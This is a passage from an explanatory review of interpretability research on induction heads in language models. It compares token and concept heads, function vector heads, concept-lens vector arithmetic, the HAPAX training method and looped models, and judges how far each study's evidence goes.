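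Trinley and colleagues take that rise to mean that the routes compete, since disabling one let the other produce the right answer. This is compatible with separate mechanisms, because two routes can use different heads and still push an answer in different directions. But it means that one route's contribution in an intact model can depend on the other's strength. The study is not a strict replication. It uses "concept" to mean a pairing of an occupation with a pronoun, and because the pronouns are single tokens, the results don't show how models copy words made of several tokens.

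Copying a single token can also depend on meaning. In *France or Spain or Germany or France*, Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026) tested how models continue sentences ending in "France or Spain or Germany or". The larger models generally repeated "France" if an earlier sentence had given two separate reasons to go there, such as a philosophy program and a mathematics program, but did not repeat it after a plain list of countries. Patching showed that the two mentions of "France" carried information about their different contexts, and Boguraev and colleagues argue that induction heads use this information to choose what to copy.

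Distance may matter too. In Oskin's tests, models could find a passage tens of thousands of tokens back if it shared a word with the question. When the question only described the passage, the success rate fell from 95% at short distances to 16% or less at 32,000 tokens and beyond. These tests measured how well models locate a passage, not what they copy from it. But the dual-route experiments used lists of only ten words, so they don't show whether concept heads work over such distances.

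### How the heads develop in training

The developers of OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b released copies of the models saved during training, so Feucht and colleagues could track how the scores of individual heads changed. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the top concept heads had high token copying scores earlier in training. This suggests that concept induction heads may develop from token induction heads, which would help explain why some heads copy both tokens and concepts. The pattern is less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

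If concept heads grow out of token heads, a model with less training might well have more heads partway through that change, as Feucht and colleagues suspect of Pythia. But saved versions of a model show only the order in which its abilities appear. A head that first copies tokens and later copies concepts might have learned to copy concepts even if it had never copied tokens. Şahin and colleagues changed the training to test whether learning from examples in a prompt depends on first learning to copy tokens.

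## What concept heads carry, and what in-context learning needs

If concept heads copy a word's meaning, their output should be much the same whichever language the word is in. In the dual-route paper, Feucht and colleagues tested this by moving the heads' outputs from one translation prompt to another.

### Separating meaning from language

Each prompt gave Llama-2-7b five example word pairs and then a word to translate. In one prompt, the model had to translate a Spanish word meaning "child" into Italian. In the other, it had to translate a Japanese word with a different meaning into Chinese. The researchers saved the outputs of the top 80 concept heads at the end of the Spanish–Italian prompt and inserted them at the end of the Japanese–Chinese one, repeating the patch for every token the model generated. The model then wrote "child" in Chinese, so the heads had carried over the meaning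 from the first prompt, while the output language still came from the second.

The effect was strongest with 80 heads. Removing 80 heads had also produced the widest gap between translation and copying random tokens, so both experiments suggest that this model's concept route involves roughly 80 heads. The patch gave similar results in Llama-3-8b and with other languages. The scoring was generous, since an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected word or a synonym anywhere in ten generated tokens.

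Feucht and colleagues describe what the heads carry as language-agnostic. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the model can express it in more than one language. If the heads carried something close to the English word "child", the model might still be able to translate it into Chinese. The researchers expect some bias toward English, because the models they studied learned mainly from English text.

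To translate a word, a model also needs information about the task, namely that it is translation and into which language. Function vector heads carry this kind of information. Eric Todd, Bau and colleagues described them in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). To find them, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task. They then replace one head's output with its average over intact prompts for that task. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information about the task.

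Patching function vector heads could change the output language while keeping the word's meaning, the opposite of patching concept heads. When Feucht and colleagues moved the outputs of function vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, Llama-2-7b translated the German word into English instead of Russian. The result depends on the languages, since the same patch from Spanish–Italian into Japanese–Chinese did not make the model write Italian. Concept patching worked least well on the combination where function vector patching worked best, so no single set of languages shows each effect at its strongest.

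The two kinds of head also overlap. In both Llama models, the top concept head is also the top function vector head, by a large margin. Across all heads, the two scores are weakly and positively correlated in each of the four models. Removing function vector heads harms translation, synonyms and antonyms, as removing concept heads does. Feucht and colleagues argue that a model needs both the task and the word, so losing either causes the same failure, and only patching can distinguish the two kinds of head.

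That reply is reasonable for the groups as a whole. Since the top head belongs to both groups, the difference between the two patches must come from the other heads. But the reply doesn't explain what the top head does. It may carry both meaning and task, or something that helps with both, such as the general kind of word that should come next. Patching it alone, and then patching each group without it, would help settle this.

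### The concept lens and the token lens

Patching shows what the heads' outputs do in a particular prompt. In their later paper on vector arithmetic, Feucht and colleagues used the heads' weights to extract the same kind of information from any hidden state. A head's output matrix O and value matrix V determine what it carries over, so they added up the products for the top 80 concept heads:

L = Σ O·V

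This sum is the concept lens. Multiplying a hidden state by L gives roughly what the concept heads would carry over if they all attended to that position. The result would be exact if all the heads were in one layer. The researchers justify adding heads from different layers by the results and by evidence that middle layers represent information in similar ways. The token lens is the same sum for the top 80 token heads.

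They tested the lenses on a well-known puzzle. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that word vectors from a small neural network supported arithmetic such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. For the capitals version, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b "She travelled to Athens", "She travelled to Greece" and so on, and took the hidden state at the last token of each place name. They then computed

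L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China

and checked whether the nearest vector was L·Beijing. With the concept lens, the nearest neighbour was the right word 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw hidden states. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model itself did when it answered from five examples.

Because the concept lens L is a matrix, transforming each word and then adding the results is the same as transforming their sum. But the lens does change the distances between words. A hidden state records a word's spelling, capital letters and grammar as well as its meaning, and these can make the wrong word the nearest one. The lens gives such differences less weight.

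The token lens works better when the task depends on spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. Either lens can turn "cow" into "cows", which changes both the meaning and the spelling, but only the token lens can turn "search" into "searches", where the ending mostly marks agreement with a subject.

The useful information also fits in relatively few dimensions. One head passes everything through 128 numbers, so its O·V matrix has a rank of at most 128, meaning that its outputs vary in at most 128 independent directions. Eighty heads together can fill all 4,096 dimensions, and the concept lens does have full rank. But when the researchers kept only its 256 strongest directions, a sixteenth of the total, and set the rest to zero, accuracy held up. Because 256 dimensions are plenty for distinguishing the limited set of words in one task, the result does not mean that the model keeps all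 its information about meaning in that many dimensions.

### Where the arithmetic fails

Some relations cannot work as a fixed step from one word to another. Suppose that subtracting "impossible" from "possible" gave a vector for "opposite". The relation runs both ways, so the same vector should result from subtracting "possible" from "impossible":

possible − impossible = impossible − possible

Adding both words to each side gives 2 · possible = 2 · impossible, so the two words would need the same vector. Relations that map many words to one have a similar problem. If "remember" and "river" both map to their first letter, R, then R − remember = R − river, so these two words would also need the same vector.

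The argument about opposites depends on the model using the same vector in both directions. In a list where the second word always adds a negative prefix, as in "likely" and "unlikely", every pair could share one negation vector without contradiction. Low accuracy on such a list would need another explanation.

These successes come from only one model, Llama-2-7b, and the nearest neighbour was chosen only from the words in the same task. The vector for Athens − Greece + China, for example, only has to be closer to Beijing than to the other places in the list. The researchers' baseline was the sum of the matrices of all the model's heads. Neither lens beat this baseline on three of the 14 tasks from Mikolov and colleagues: turning adjectives into adverbs, forming comparatives such as "bigger", and forming superlatives such as "greatest". Present participles were oddly hard for such a simple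 change, and the nearest neighbour was often a word already in the sum.

The lens's accuracy also depends on context. It was much lower on currencies without the opening "You will have to pay in", perhaps because a word such as "real" is not obviously a currency by itself. The lens can extract only the meaning the model has already computed by that position.

In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) looked for related arithmetic in six other models. Along certain directions in the hidden states, a linear formula usually predicted the answer's value very well from the values for the question word and the separator. When they shuffled the answers, the formula predicted almost nothing. But shuffling breaks every link between an example's tokens, including any that arise because the tokens share a prompt, so the result does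 not show that the models find answers by adding vectors. Lee and Vijayan also did not examine concept heads.

### Which heads few-shot tasks depend on

In the dual-route paper's abstract, Feucht and colleagues suggest that concept heads may matter more broadly for in-context learning than token heads do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reflects the older view, which gave token heads the larger role. It treated the ability to repeat an arbitrary sequence as a simple form of few-shot learning (learning a task from a few examples in the prompt).

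Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared token induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ablated heads of each kind and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still hurt more than removing random heads, which at first seems to support the older view.

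The explanation is that some heads do some of both. Few heads ranked in the top 2% for both scores, but a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than about 90% to 95% of all heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test, leaving the top function vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did serious harm even with the top induction heads left in place.

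They also found that Olsson and colleagues had earlier measured in-context learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads matter more for that measure in all but the smaller models, which makes sense because a longer text contains more to copy. The measure is a poor indicator of whether a model can learn a task from examples.

Yin and Steinhardt did not test concept heads, and their results do not show that concept heads are unimportant. In Llama-2-7b, one of their 12 models, the top function vector head is also the top concept head, so removing function vector heads probably removed the strongest concept head too.

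In their study of training, induction heads in the Pythia models appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but none changed from function vector heads to induction heads. Token copying might therefore be something a model needs while it learns but hardly uses for these tasks afterwards, a possibility that removing heads from a finished model cannot test.

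### Training with less reason to copy

Şahin and colleagues tested it by changing which tokens a model is trained to predict. They named their method HAPAX, after *hapax legomenon*, the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Training normally adjusts a language model's weights to make each next token in the training text more likely. HAPAX skips this adjustment for any token that completes a pair of tokens already seen in the same stretch of text, because a token induction head could predict it by copying. The model still reads these tokens, but isn't trained to predict them.

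The researchers trained two billion-parameter models on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which learned from all but 31.7% of them. On repeated strings of random tokens, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's. Learning from fewer tokens does not by itself explain the drop. After 5,000 steps, the normal model scored 93.7% on this test, a model that skipped the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, and the HAPAX model scored 13.3%.

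They then gave both models 34 tasks that call for a new answer, such as naming Cairo after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing. Each prompt had five examples. In some tasks the right answer can still turn up among the examples by chance, so the researchers also ran a version that kept it out. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Kind of task | Normal | HAPAX | Normal, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
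|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about letters, such as capitalizing (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts, such as capitals (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level tasks, such as judging sentiment (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

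Neither version is quite fair to both models, because letting answers recur rewards copying a likely label, while preventing it favors a model that avoids repetition. Sentiment has only two possible answers, so when the right one is excluded, all five examples show the wrong one. The HAPAX model scored 36.8% on that test and the normal model 2.7%, probably more because the HAPAX model avoids repetition than because it judges sentiment better.

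The second and fourth rows are better evidence, because keeping the answer out made almost no difference there. The HAPAX model did better than the normal model in both. It put verbs into the past tense correctly 78% of the time, compared with 55%. So a model can learn at least some tasks from examples with much less token copying. But the HAPAX model was much worse at picking answers out of the prompt. When asked to choose the first of three listed items, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 95% for the normal model.

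The results reveal less about the tasks that depend most on concept heads in the dual-route paper. Translation averaged only 6.1% and 4.3%, and both models scored below 3% on synonyms and antonyms. Small differences between such low scores reveal little about how either model does these tasks. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern on translation with somewhat more informative scores, 13.3% with HAPAX and 9.6% without. The larger HAPAX model also did slightly better over all 34 tasks, with 25.2% against 23.0%, and the gap widened to 30.3% against 18.4% when answers were kept out.

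There were also few training runs. The main comparison is between single models, and its margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs. The researchers trained two more pairs on different hardware and with different numerical precision, and these showed similar trends. In all three pairs of billion-parameter models, HAPAX left only one or two of the 128 heads with strong induction behaviour, compared with eight to twelve in the normal models.

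A stricter version of HAPAX also left out tokens that resembled a predictable one, 52.5% of the total. It cut the copying of random tokens by 89%, but average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9%. Şahin and colleagues caution that this version probably removes useful training unrelated to copying. But its translation score rose to 7.9%, the highest of the three models with a billion parameters.

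The most relevant evidence on concept heads is in an appendix, where Şahin and colleagues used the patching test from the dual-route paper and found similar concept copying scores in the normal and HAPAX models. This counts against the idea that concept heads can develop only out of strong token heads, though HAPAX weakened token copying without eliminating it. The similar scores also fit the way HAPAX treats a name that recurs after a different word. The name's first token still counts in training and only the rest is excluded, so the model is still trained to some extent to predict that a name will come up again.

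The researchers write in the limitations section that function vector heads and concept heads both remain causally important under HAPAX. The appendix supports this with ablations for function vector heads, but the only evidence for concept heads is their patching scores, which show that the heads exist but not that the model needs them for any of the 34 tasks. The researchers also ablated induction heads and previous-token heads. Removing the top two previous-token heads brought the normal model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model lost less accuracy.

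### Models that reuse their layers

How much a model relies on token heads also depends on how its developers build it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard 36-layer model with a grown model and a looped model. The grown model started training with four layers and reached 36 as the researchers repeatedly duplicated its middle layers. The looped model runs the same block of eight layers twice. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

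When Kapl and colleagues removed large numbers of induction heads while sparing the top function vector heads, the grown and looped models lost more few-shot accuracy than the standard one. Duplication may be part of the reason, since ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Removing function vector heads still reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did in all three models, consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's earlier finding.

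These findings are compatible with the HAPAX results, because a model may come to rely on a mechanism that it could have learned to do without. But Kapl and colleagues did not test concept heads either. To test whether concept heads matter broadly for in-context learning, researchers could remove them while keeping the top function vector heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did with induction heads. In the Llama models, this would leave the strongest concept head in place.
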